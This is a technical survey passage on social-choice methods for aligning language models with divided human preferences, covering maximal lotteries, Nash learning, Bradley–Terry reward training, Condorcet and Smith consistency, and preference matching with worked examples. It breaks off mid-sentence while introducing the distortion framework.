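### Reaching a lottery without a central trainer

An urn procedure that Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt described in 2024 can approximate the maximal lottery without a neural network or a list of margins. Each ball is labelled with one option. In each round, a randomly chosen voter draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which becomes that round's decision. The voter relabels the losing ball with the winning option and returns both balls to the urn. Occasionally, someone relabels a random ball with a random option, so that no option disappears permanently.

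If the urn is large, two different options $x$ and $y$ with shares $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ meet with probability $2p(x)p(y)$. The winner gains one ball, so the expected change in the number of balls for $x$ is

$$2\,p(x)\sum_y p(y)\,M(x,y).$$

This is $x$'s margin over the whole urn, weighted by $x$'s share. If the urn holds equal numbers of A, B and C and the voters come from the three-group population, B gains 0.044 balls per round on average, A gains 0.022 and C loses 0.067. When the urn is 50% A, 20% B and 30% C, all the expected changes are zero. The process is closely related to self-play with small steps, but it uses a single voter's choice instead of the estimated win rate. Brandl and Brandt prove that if the urn is large and relabelling is rare, the long-run frequencies of the decisions come close to a maximal lottery.

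Voters don't have to submit full rankings, and they can join or leave while the procedure runs. The procedure also doesn't need stored copies of earlier policies, because the group acts on every round's decision and the theorem describes the average of those decisions. The options must be known in advance, so the procedure suits a committee's recurring choices better than open-ended text. Benjamin Heymann adapted the procedure to AI systems in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (2025) by letting the lottery depend on the user's context, so people in different situations can face different lotteries.

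*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* studies a setting in which several models learn at once. Each model has its own preference data and can observe some of the others' policies, as might happen when institutions cannot share their data. In every round, each model shifts towards responses that beat a *challenger*, the policy it compares responses with, and pays a KL penalty for leaving a reference. Both can be fixed or an average over the models it observes, and this choice determines the voting rule that the network ends up following:

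| Reference | Challenger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| fixed | fixed | each model optimises for its own data, with no interaction |
| averaged | fixed | all models settle on the response with the highest weighted sum of rewards |
| fixed | averaged | models keep different policies, and any weighted mean of these is approximately a maximal lottery |
| averaged | averaged | the collective policy, averaged over rounds, is approximately a maximal lottery |

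In the paper's example, one model strongly prefers a first response, with a reward of 6, and two mildly prefer a second, with a reward of 1. The first model has a quarter of the influence in the network. The winner depends on which of two rules the training uses, and nobody in the network chose either. With an averaged reference and a fixed challenger, the sizes of the rewards count, and the first response wins by 1.5 to 0.75. With both averaged, only win rates count. The first model then contributes at most 0.125, the weighted value of a certain win, while the other two together contribute about 0.17, so the second response wins.

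When both are averaged, the result is a maximal lottery in which people don't automatically count equally. A model's weight is its share of the network's long-run attention divided by its penalty weight, so a faulty or manipulated model that many others observe can shift the outcome even in a very large network. The lottery appears only in the average over rounds, and no single model may ever follow it. The paper's test with real language models used a fixed challenger instead. In that test, three models trained on different attributes of a human-rated dataset settled on the response that the weighted sum of rewards predicts.

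## The three-colour experiment with maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, tested more directly whether a language model can learn the maximal lottery for a divided population, which benchmark scores from a single judge cannot show. They invented populations with known preferences and trained a small language model to name a favourite colour. They conclude that maximal lotteries should replace reward training, but only one of their three results, on cyclic preferences, depends on randomising. The other two show the effect of majority rule, which developers can also get from a deterministic reward.

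### Five voters

Two of five voters rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. The table shows how many voters prefer each colour to each of the others.

| | over red | over green | over blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

The totals are Borda scores, so an ideal Bradley–Terry fit ranks red first. But three of the five voters put blue first, which makes blue the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery always selects it.

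Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2 and both methods choose blue. Everybody prefers red to green, yet adding green changes the choice under reward training from blue to red. Green is a clone of red, and red gets five of its seven points by beating green, so this is another case of Borda's sensitivity to clones.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the choice of red counterintuitive, although no voter ranks red last and two rank blue last. If each voter values their first choice at 1 and their last at 0, red has the higher average value whenever the three supporters of blue value red at more than one third. Pairwise comparisons don't record these values. The example proves that reward training can overrule a majority, but it doesn't show whether this leaves people worse off on average.

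### People who are indifferent

The paper also extends the link between Nash learning and maximal lotteries to people who have no preference between two responses. Let $P(a \succ b)$ be the share who strictly prefer $a$, and $P(a \sim b)$ the share who are indifferent. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,\sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\Big(P(a \succ b) + \tfrac12 P(a \sim b)\Big)\pi'(b).$$

The shares for $a$, for $b$ and for indifference add up to one, so the bracket equals one half plus half the majority margin of $a$ over $b$. This is the same as in Nash learning without ties, so the solution is again a maximal lottery.

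Counting a tie as one half is essential. Nobody strictly prefers a text to itself, so otherwise a response would score zero against itself, and each policy would gain by differing from its opponent. In the 60–40 split, the policy with the best worst-case score would then give the majority's answer only 40% of the time. Munos and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the two shares in any comparison to add up to one.

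Annotators usually have to pick a response even when they don't care. Maura-Rivero and colleagues assume that indifferent people choose at random, so each response's recorded share already includes half of them. Suppose 30% of people prefer A, 20% prefer B and 50% are indifferent. The recorded split is then 55–45, and the lottery correctly returns A, but no one can tell from the data that half the population had no preference.

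The paper recommends randomising the order of the two responses, which cancels any habit of picking whichever comes first but not habits that depend on the text itself. If more than 60% of the indifferent people in this example choose B because it is longer, B gets most of the recorded choices and all of the lottery's probability moves from A to B.

### Training a model to name a colour

The experiments used three copies of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, in its base version without instruction tuning. One copy became a reward model. The second became a policy trained on that reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The third became a policy trained with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues. The prompt asked for a favourite colour and ended in the middle of the answer, so the model only had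 to add the colour.

Each dataset contained 2,048 comparisons. For each comparison, a program drew two colours at random, drew a voter from the population, and recorded which colour that voter preferred. Besides the five voters, with and without green, the researchers used a population split equally among three rankings: red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green. Its majority preferences form a cycle, since two-thirds of voters prefer red to green, two-thirds prefer green to blue, and two-thirds prefer blue to red.

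| Population | Maximal lottery | Reward training | SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| five voters, three colours | blue | red, almost always | blue, almost always |
| same voters, without green | blue | blue, almost always | blue, almost always |
| three groups in a cycle | one third each | green, always | about one third each |

All three results agree with the theory. For the five voters, SPO moves to blue because blue wins 60% of comparisons against a policy that mostly returns red. Once blue is common, red and green each win only 40% of comparisons against it, so the policy stays on blue.

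Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives. Their test involves a Condorcet winner, which keeps its 100% probability when a losing colour is removed. In their cyclic population, removing green would raise blue from one third to 100% and cut red to zero. The independence that Brandl and Brandt proved allows this change.

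Some papers claim the opposite, that reward training does satisfy independence. Maura-Rivero and colleagues trace the contradiction to a different definition of independence, which Wanqiao Xu and co-workers took from the psychologist Duncan Luce. It requires the ratio between two responses' probabilities to stay the same when other responses become available. Under this definition, independence can be a defect. Adding "feline" to a list containing "cat" and "dog" should lower the probability of "cat" and leave that of "dog" unchanged, which changes the ratio between them.

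### How the training settings affect the comparison

The experiment trained both policies without a KL penalty. Without one, a reward-trained policy moves towards the colour with the highest reward, however small its lead. In the cyclic population the three colours have equal Borda scores, so any lead comes from chance. With 2,048 comparisons, sampling error typically makes two fitted rewards differ by about 0.06. Under a KL penalty with $\tau = 0.1$ and a uniform reference policy, that difference would make one colour only 1.8 times as likely as the other. With $\tau = 1$, the two would be almost equally likely. The collapse onto green therefore depends on the lack of a penalty as well as on the Bradley–Terry model.

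The error in the five-voter case is more robust. The best-fitting reward for red is about 0.31 higher than for blue. With a uniform reference policy, red would get 95% of the probability at $\tau = 0.1$ and would still lead blue 51% to 38% at $\tau = 1$, so this kind of penalty makes the wrong choice less frequent but doesn't correct it.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues concede that their argument assumes a negligible penalty, but argue that a larger one only moves the policy back towards the pretrained model, which has not been aligned with anyone's preferences. They compare that model to a random dictatorship in which people who wrote more of the training text are more likely to be chosen. This is a fair objection to using the penalty to represent disagreement. In the cyclic experiment, though, a uniform reference policy would have produced nearly the same answer as the lottery.

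SPO also had advantages that the reward-trained policy did not. Its training included a stronger bonus for entropy, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability, and 10% of each batch consisted of colours drawn uniformly at random. SPO took the vote shares directly from the dataset, whereas reward training relied on a fitted model. The two methods also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of training epochs, although the paper describes its settings as chosen for a fair comparison.

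The entropy bonus matters most in the cyclic test because the maximal lottery for three equal groups is uniform, and a bonus of any strength pushes the policy towards uniformity. The bonus was evidently too weak to stop SPO from settling on blue in the other tests, so preferences did influence the outcome. But a result of equal thirds doesn't show whether the policy found the maximal lottery or just spread out when no colour had a clear advantage.

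Groups of unequal size would make a better test. The maximal lottery for the 40%, 35% and 25% groups gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. An entropy bonus with a weight of 0.1 would change the equilibrium to about 44%, 32% and 24%. Swamy and colleagues ran such a test, but without a language model.

### Majority rule without a lottery

When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery involves no randomness, and developers can reach the same answer by changing the labels. They could replace the five voters' 3–2 split between blue and red with a single label marking blue as better, and do the same for the other pairs, so that every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. The fit then ranks each response by the number of rivals it beats by majority, by the same argument that links Bradley–Terry to Borda. This number is the *Copeland score*, after A. H. Copeland, who proposed the rule in 1951. Blue scores 2,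 red 1 and green 0, so blue gets the highest reward. The fit again needs a small penalty on large rewards to keep them finite.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) attributes this use of majority labels to Jiancong Xiao and co-workers, but *Diverging Preferences* (2024) had already described a majority vote over several annotators' labels as standard in training reward models. Where developers train on majority labels, the ideal reward follows the Copeland rule and the five-voter objection does not apply.

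Majority labels also discard the size of the majority, since 51–49 and 99–1 splits produce the same label. Nothing in such labels trains a reward model to score contested responses closer together than uncontested ones. *Diverging Preferences* found that reward models give contested pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs with high agreement. Training on every annotator's label did not remove the problem, so majority labels are not its only cause.

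The Copeland result assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study rewards that are linear in fixed features of the responses, so some rankings are impossible. They want the learning method to satisfy two properties. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher reward. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires the method to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, whenever such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it.

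A linear Bradley–Terry fit can violate both. In the counterexample, a majority and a minority rank three widely separated responses in opposite orders, and each response has a near copy. Everyone prefers the copy of the third response to the original. The two are so close in feature space that comparing them barely affects the loss. The disputed pairs therefore determine the reward, which ranks the original above its copy.

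Fitting to majority labels restores pairwise majority consistency, but the learned reward can still contradict a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen with every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. Sometimes no linear reward agrees with all the majorities, so the rule has to contradict one. Because the rule doesn't use the vote counts, that majority may be unanimous.

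Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, also uses the unanimous preferences. It fills a ranking from the top, giving each place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that a linear reward can put there without contradicting the earlier places or any unanimous preference. The rule has both properties. It also puts a response first whenever more than half of the voters do, and keeps the winner first if a voter moves it up. The proof assumes that some linear reward could produce each voter's ranking. For the five voters, the rule returns blue, red, green. Ge and colleagues report no experiments with it.

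Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption. They add an individual correction to each response's linear reward and find the smallest total correction that satisfies the required preferences. If the majorities form a cycle, the method leaves out enough of them to break the cycle, but never a unanimous one. The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a new response gets only the linear part of its reward, and the guarantee doesn't cover it.

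| Method, with linear rewards | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on all labels | can fail | can fail |
| fit to majority labels | can fail | holds |
| leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | holds | holds |
| linear reward with corrections | holds | holds |

Using a more flexible reward model does not fix the ordinary fit. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can both fail even when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. They show that Pareto optimality holds for linear rewards in an idealised setting where the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and the two responses are always equally far apart, but pairwise majority consistency can still fail there. Choosing the comparisons carefully can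 therefore protect unanimous preferences, but respecting majorities requires a different rule or different labels.

### Cycles and real annotators

Deterministic rewards cannot resolve a cycle satisfactorily. In the colour cycle, each colour beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three have the same Copeland score. The correction method has to ignore at least one of three equally large majorities, and nothing in the preferences indicates which. Whichever colour comes first, two-thirds of the population prefer the same other colour to it. In the population with groups of 40%, 35% and 25%, ignoring the narrowest majority would put A first, although 60% prefer C to A. The *Jackpot!* paper's case for randomising therefore rests on its third experiment, and the practical importance of that case depends on how often real preferences form cycles.

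Evidence from real people is indirect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable error into a part caused by features that fail to distinguish responses and a part caused by preferences that no single reward can reproduce. It measures both on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgements of chatbot conversations. More detailed features reduced the first part and increased the second, so the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. With coarse features, a cycle in preferences can go undetected because the model treats the responses in it as the same.

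However, the second part of the error can arise without a majority cycle. The five voters have no cycle and a clear Condorcet winner, but no single reward can reproduce their preferences. The best Bradley–Terry reward predicts that 58% of them prefer red to blue, when the true share is 40%.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested their method on rankings collected for the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements intended to find common ground in a group. In each of 2,710 groups, five people ranked four statements. Using samples of 500 groups, the researchers counted how often the linear part of the reward contradicted a unanimous or majority preference that the method had tried to satisfy. The version designed to minimise these contradictions produced them for 1.39% of pairs, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley–Terry fit using the same features. The count covers the comparisons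 used for fitting, so it doesn't show how well either reward would rank new statements.

*Jackpot!* has no experiment of its own with real annotators and relies on two earlier summarisation studies, including the one by Munos and colleagues. The Habermas Machine rankings would allow a more direct test. With five strict rankings per group, each set of four statements has exactly one maximal lottery, which researchers could compare with a trained policy's output. Nasipuri and colleagues used the rankings only to compare deterministic rewards.

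## When the equilibrium mixes answers and when it does not

Advocates of equilibrium training argue that it keeps minority views among a model's answers. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove theorems about this claim in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. They study the game as the KL penalty shrinks to zero, so any mixing must come from the preferences, and they assume no two responses split the population exactly evenly.

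In the 60–40 split, the majority's answer is a Condorcet winner, so the unpenalised equilibrium returns it every time. The unpenalised equilibrium never mixes in a two-sided dispute, because two answers cannot form a cycle.

### Ranked groups of responses

With more than two responses, the outcome depends on a grouping that Liu and colleagues describe. Without ties, any set of responses divides in exactly one way into ordered groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$ such that every response in an earlier group beats every response in a later one, and each group is either a single response or a set with a majority cycle running through all its members. $S_1$ is the Smith set. Suppose we add two responses, D and E, to the example of the three-group population. If everybody ranks both below A, B and C, and most people prefer D to E, the groups are {A, B, C}, {D} and {E}.

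The equilibrium uses only responses from $S_1$. Suppose a lottery sometimes returns a response from a later group. If it never returns one from $S_1$, any member of $S_1$ beats it. Otherwise, an opponent can use only the $S_1$ part of the lottery, with the probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Against this opponent, the original lottery ties on average when it returns a response from $S_1$ and loses when it returns any other, so its overall margin is negative and it cannot be maximal.

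If $S_1$ has one member, that member is the Condorcet winner. Otherwise every response loses to at least one other. The equilibrium therefore mixes exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, as voting theorists already knew for maximal lotteries. Liu and colleagues add that a mixed equilibrium uses at least three responses. If it used only two, an opponent could beat it by always returning the one that beats the other.

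The equilibrium can return a single response even when some of the responses form a cycle. For example, if A, B and C form a cycle but everybody ranks a fourth response above all three, the equilibrium always returns the fourth.

The equilibrium also does not have to use all of $S_1$. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, and the following three equal groups reproduce its majorities.

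| Share of people | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one third | D | A | B | C |
| one third | B | C | D | A |
| one third | C | A | B | D |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, while D beats A but loses to B and C, each time by a two-thirds majority. All four responses belong to the Smith set. The only equilibrium returns A, B and C with probability one third each and never returns D, which would win only 4/9 of its comparisons with that lottery. Yet D is the favourite of a third of the population, and A is nobody's favourite. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an equilibrium can leave some preferences unrepresented in this way and call for refined methods that would avoid it.

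### How likely a mixture is under random rankings

How often the equilibrium mixes depends on how often there is no Condorcet winner. The simplest model for estimating this is *impartial culture*, in which each person independently draws a ranking and all rankings are equally likely. With three people and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) form a cycle. The figure approaches 8.8% as the number of people grows. Liu and colleagues instead simulated populations by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings at random, and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

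Their main results use the more general *Luce model*. Each response $y$ has a positive weight $\lambda_y$. A person picks a first choice with probabilities proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. People draw their rankings independently. For a fixed number $m \ge 3$ of people, and weights that stay between two positive bounds as the number $n$ of responses grows, Liu and colleagues prove that

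$$\Pr(\text{some cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}, \qquad \Pr(\text{Condorcet winner}) \approx n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants and the approximation ignores constant and logarithmic factors. With three people, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$. With an even number of people it falls like $1/n$. It still goes to zero if a minority of the people have arbitrary rankings. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning is likely to produce diverse responses where reward training would collapse to one.

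The conclusion depends on keeping the number of people fixed. In the Luce model, a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\lambda_y/(\lambda_y + \lambda_{y'})$, which is the Bradley–Terry model. For a given list of responses with unequal weights, a large enough population will therefore almost certainly have no cycles, and the response with the highest weight will be the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel's majorities differ by chance from those of the population it came from. Dong and colleagues cite the result as showing that cycles become near-certain as the pool of annotators grows, but in the theorem the pool is fixed and the number of responses grows. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when both grow together.

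The limit can also be far away. Suppose one response has a weight of 100, a thousand others each have a weight of 1, and the panel has three people. Each rival has about a 0.03% chance of beating the favourite, so the favourite has at least a 70% chance of beating all thousand.

A further difficulty is that real responses come in clusters, so a mixture over many texts can still express only one opinion. This happens if a thousand texts each argue for one of two positions, and 60% of people prefer every text for the first position to every text for the second, with otherwise random tastes in wording. Majority preferences among the wordings of the first position may well form cycles, and the equilibrium will then mix several of them. The Smith set contains no text for the second position, so the other 40% never see their view.

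Liu and colleagues caution that annotators typically rank only a few responses and that training stops before converging, so reward-trained models collapse only partly in practice.

### Evidence from actual comparisons

Because any majority cycle contains a cycle of three responses, researchers counting cycles only need to check triples. A useful count should also exclude near-ties, which a few more annotators might reverse. Dong and colleagues do this by requiring each of the three majorities to exceed one half by at least a chosen margin.

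The available figures mostly don't measure how often majority preferences form cycles. Liu and colleagues cite one documented cycle, from a 2001 paper by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard on a large electorate, but do not estimate a frequency. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* used four datasets of 216 to 363 cyclic examples, but it constructed the cycles from ratings of chatbot responses by changing the criterion from one pair to the next. For example, response A might be rated above B on honesty, B above C on helpfulness, and C above A on honesty. Such data can test whether a preference model can represent cycles, but they don't show that any group of people has cyclic majorities.

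*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a much more striking number, with at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of knowledge for language models. The alternatives are the language models, and the "voters" are measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. The search covered every set of three measures out of six, and a subject counted if it had even one cycle among all the models compared. We can learn something from this result about ranking models on conflicting criteria, but little about how often people's preferences over answers to one prompt are cyclic.

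Theory suggests cycles should be rare in some disputes. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median person's favourite is a Condorcet winner if the options lie along a line, such as from left to right in politics, and each person likes options less the further they are from that person's favourite in either direction. An unpenalised equilibrium would then give everyone that answer, however far apart people's views are. Cycles seem more plausible when answers differ in several respects, such as accuracy, tone and length.

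### Changing the payoff

Developers could also change the game. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, apply a function $\Psi$ to each preference share before using it as the payoff:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big].$$

Setting $\Psi(t) = t$ gives Nash learning. With $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$ and Bradley–Terry preferences, the payoff becomes $r(y) - r(y')$. The opponent's response then does not affect which response is best, so the game reduces to reward maximisation.

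For a general $\Psi$, the two players may need different policies, and Shi and colleagues study the first player's. They show which choices of $\Psi$ guarantee three properties, again assuming no ties. One is *Smith consistency*, which means that the policy returns only responses in the Smith set.

| Property | Condition on $\Psi$ |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | $\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t \ge \tfrac12$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
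| Condorcet consistency, and mixing whenever there is no Condorcet winner | $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) \ge 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |
| Smith consistency | $\Psi(t) + \Psi(1-t) = 2\Psi(\tfrac12)$ for all $t$, and $\Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12)$ for $t < \tfrac12$ |

Each condition is both necessary and sufficient, although the last two results assume that $\Psi$ is continuous at one half.

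To prove Condorcet consistency, suppose the condition holds and there is a Condorcet winner. Always returning the winner earns at least $\Psi(\tfrac12)$ against any opponent. A policy that sometimes returns another response earns less than $\Psi(\tfrac12)$ against an opponent who always returns the winner. So always returning the winner is the only solution.

Two responses are enough to show that the condition is necessary. Suppose a share $t > \tfrac12$ prefers the first. Always returning the first response guarantees at most $\Psi(\tfrac12)$, its payoff against itself. If $\Psi(1-t)$ were at least $\Psi(\tfrac12)$, always returning the second would guarantee just as much, so the first would not be the only solution. If instead $\Psi(t)$ were below $\Psi(\tfrac12)$, always returning the first would do worst against the second, and occasionally returning the second would improve that worst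 case.

The condition is weak, since $\Psi$ does not even have to be increasing. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. If a learned preference model predicts every majority correctly and counts a response as tied with itself, the game's equilibrium is still the Condorcet winner, however inaccurate the predicted shares are.

The other two properties are easier to lose. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle with majorities of 70%, and each of them beats D by 52 to 48. Let $\Psi$ leave shares of one half or more unchanged but double the shortfall of any share below one half, so that $\Psi(0.48) = 0.46$ and $\Psi(0.3) = 0.1$. This function is Condorcet-consistent. An equal mixture of A, B and C scores $(0.5 + 0.7 + 0.1)/3 \approx 0.43$ against any of the three, while D scores 0.46. The solution therefore returns D every time, although D loses to every other response.

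A function that doubles the surpluses above one half satisfies the condition for mixing but not the one for Smith consistency. If we replace D with three responses that form their own 70% cycle, the solution gives them about 24% of the probability in total, even though each loses to A, B and C.

Several familiar payoffs are Smith-consistent, including the plain share, the log-odds and Kreweras's version, which uses only the direction of each majority. Smith consistency limits which responses can appear but does not determine their probabilities, and these payoffs produce different lotteries for the three-group population. The maximal lottery gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%, while the log-odds payoff gives them about 52%, 19% and 29%.

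### Preference models that depend on the order

For a learned preference model, the symmetry condition for Smith consistency means that its two predictions for a pair must sum to one:

$$\hat P(y \succ y') + \hat P(y' \succ y) = 1.$$

True population shares satisfy this condition automatically. A neural network that reads two texts in sequence may not, because swapping the texts gives it a different input. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use do not guarantee the condition, including those in the papers that introduced Nash learning and SPPO.

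In the example with D, the doubled shortfalls describe a preference model that predicts a 70% chance that people prefer A to B, but only a 10% chance that they prefer B to A. The model is right about which response wins in every pair, but training with it would still lead to D. The game is also no longer symmetric, so a single policy may be unable to play both sides, which self-play methods require.

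Developers can correct this by querying the model in both orders and using

$$\tfrac12\big(\hat P(y \succ y') + 1 - \hat P(y' \succ y)\big).$$

In the example, the corrected prediction is 80% for A over B and 53% for A over D. These differ from the true shares, but each sums to 100% with the prediction for the reverse comparison, and the equilibrium is again an equal mixture of A, B and C. The correction doubles the number of model calls. Shi and colleagues recommend designing preference models that satisfy the condition by construction.

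### Preference matching

Even a Smith-consistent game returns only the majority's answer in the 60–40 split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that a model should instead reproduce the proportions. They give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, for which the size of the majority matters as well as its direction. Their target, the *preference-matching policy*, is

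$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z} e^{r(z)}},$$

where $r$ is the Bradley–Terry reward. In the 60–40 split, $e^{r}$ is 1.5 times as large for the majority's answer, so the target is 60% and 40%. If people's rankings follow the Luce model, the target also equals the share of people who rank each response first.

To reach this policy, Xiao and colleagues look for a term $R$ that depends only on a response's own probability, such that maximising $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y) + R(\pi(y))]$ always yields $\pi^*$. Setting the derivatives to zero at $\pi^*$ leads to the differential equation

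$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0,$$

whose solutions are $R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + C_2/\pi$. The terms with $C_1$ and $C_2$ add only constants to the objective, so the method amounts to maximising reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly one on the entropy.

Up to a constant, this objective equals that of ordinary reward training with a uniform reference policy and $\tau = 1$, which preserves the 60–40 split. The unpenalised equilibrium does not preserve the split, but the two methods are not directly comparable because only reward training includes a penalty here. Xiao and colleagues prove that a policy trained with a KL penalty towards a non-uniform reference generally does not match preferences, because it inherits the reference's bias.

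| Training target for the 60–40 split | Majority's answer |
|---|---|
| unpenalised equilibrium | 100% |
| reward maximisation without a penalty | 100% |
| reward training, uniform reference, $\tau = 1$ | 60% |
| reward training, reference 80–20 for the minority's answer, $\tau = 1$ | 27% |
| preference matching, minority's answer in two equally liked versions | 43% |

The last row shows a weakness of the target itself. Each version of an answer gets its own share of the probability, so adding a paraphrase of the minority's answer lowers the probability of the majority's answer.

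The guarantee assumes that the reward model describes people's preferences correctly, that the policy can represent any distribution, and that training finds the exact optimum. Xiao and colleagues want matching only for prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or taste.

The method failed when applied directly to text. OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, produced unreadable answers after preference-matching training. Its perplexity, a measure that is usually low for natural text, was above 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard reward training. A likely reason is the number of possible texts. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of ten tokens, nearly all of them meaningless. Even if each meaningless sequence scored 20 points below a good answer, making it about half a billion times less likely, together they would take almost all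 of the probability.

Xiao and colleagues therefore match preferences only among meaningful responses and heavily penalise all others. With this change, the KL divergence between the trained policy and the target fell from 1.16 under standard reward training to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. The target comes from the reward model, so these results show a closer match to people's preferences only as far as the reward model is accurate.

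### Why no payoff achieves matching

Preference matching works by modifying reward training, and Shi and colleagues ask whether a game could achieve it too. Under the Bradley–Terry model there is always a Condorcet winner, so any Condorcet-consistent payoff returns a single response. But a payoff could give up Condorcet consistency in order to match proportions. Shi and colleagues prove that this does not help either, under the following assumptions about the payoff $\alpha_{ij}$ when response $i$ meets response $j$:

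- The payoff of a response against itself is a constant $C$.
- For different responses, $\alpha_{ij} = f(\pi^*_i/\pi^*_j)$ for some smooth function $f$.
- Neither $C$ nor $f$ depends on the target $\pi^*$ or on the number of responses $n$.

The ratio is a natural input because, under Bradley–Terry, the share who prefer $i$ to $j$ is $\pi^*_i/(\pi^*_i + \pi^*_j)$, which depends only on that ratio. The theorem therefore covers any smooth $\Psi$ applied to the preference share. By the theorem, no single payoff of this kind makes $\pi^*$ the only solution for every target $\pi^*$ that gives all responses positive probability.

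The proof starts from the fact that if $\pi^*$ is the only solution, it must earn the same against every response $j$:

$$\sum_i \pi^*_i\,\alpha_{ij} = t \quad \text{for all } j.$$

This has to hold for every target, so it must still hold after a tiny amount of probability moves from one response to another. Comparing the equations before and after the move shows that $f(x) + x f'(x)$ is constant, which means $f(x) = C_2/x + C_3$. Substituting this back gives

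$$C_3 + \big(C + (n-1)C_2 - C_3\big)\,\pi^*_j = t.$$

The left side can be the same for all $j$ only if the bracket is zero, so $C_3 = C + (n-1)C_2$. Then either $f$ depends on $n$, which the assumptions rule out, or $C_2 = 0$. If $C_2 = 0$, all payoffs are equal and every policy is a solution.

Matching is possible if $n$ is known. Shi and colleagues give a payoff of $-\pi^*_j/\pi^*_i$ for two different responses and $n - 1$ for a response against itself. In the 60–40 split, the majority's answer earns −0.67 against the minority's, the minority's earns −1.5 against the majority's, and either earns 1 against itself. The solution plays the majority's answer 60% of the time and the minority's 40%, but the game rewards a player for giving the same answer as the opponent, and even the more popular answer loses points when the two differ. For a language model, $n$ is also unknown and enormous.

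The theorem covers games without a penalty, and Shi and colleagues suggest that regularisation may be crucial for matching. In Nash learning with the plain share as payoff, a KL penalty can produce 60–40, but the weight that does so gives the wrong proportions for other splits. The log-odds payoff avoids this because it equals $r(y) - r(y')$ under Bradley–Terry. With a uniform reference and $\tau = 1$, each player then faces the same problem as in preference-matching reward training, and the equilibrium is exactly $\pi^*$. The regularised log-odds game also has an equilibrium when preferences are cyclic. For the three-group population it is about 38% A, 36% B and 27% C. It is unclear whether these proportions are right, because Shi and colleagues leave open what preference matching should mean when no Bradley–Terry reward fits.

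## Average user satisfaction under reward training and under the lottery

Average user satisfaction reflects how much an answer is worth to the people who receive it, which a majority win or a matched proportion does not. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, judge training methods by this average, which they consider a minimal requirement for serving a diverse population. They prove that no method can guarantee the best average from anonymous comparisons, and that the maximal lottery has the best guarantee possible. Reward training's guarantee is worse, though how much worse depends on how developers collect the comparisons, and later work has narrowed part of the gap.

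### Utilities behind the comparisons

In their model, each user gives every response $x$ a utility $u(x)$ between 0 and 1. The average over all users is $U(x)$, and a policy's average utility $U(\pi)$ is the average of $U$ over the responses it draws. Users never report these numbers. They only compare pairs, and a user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

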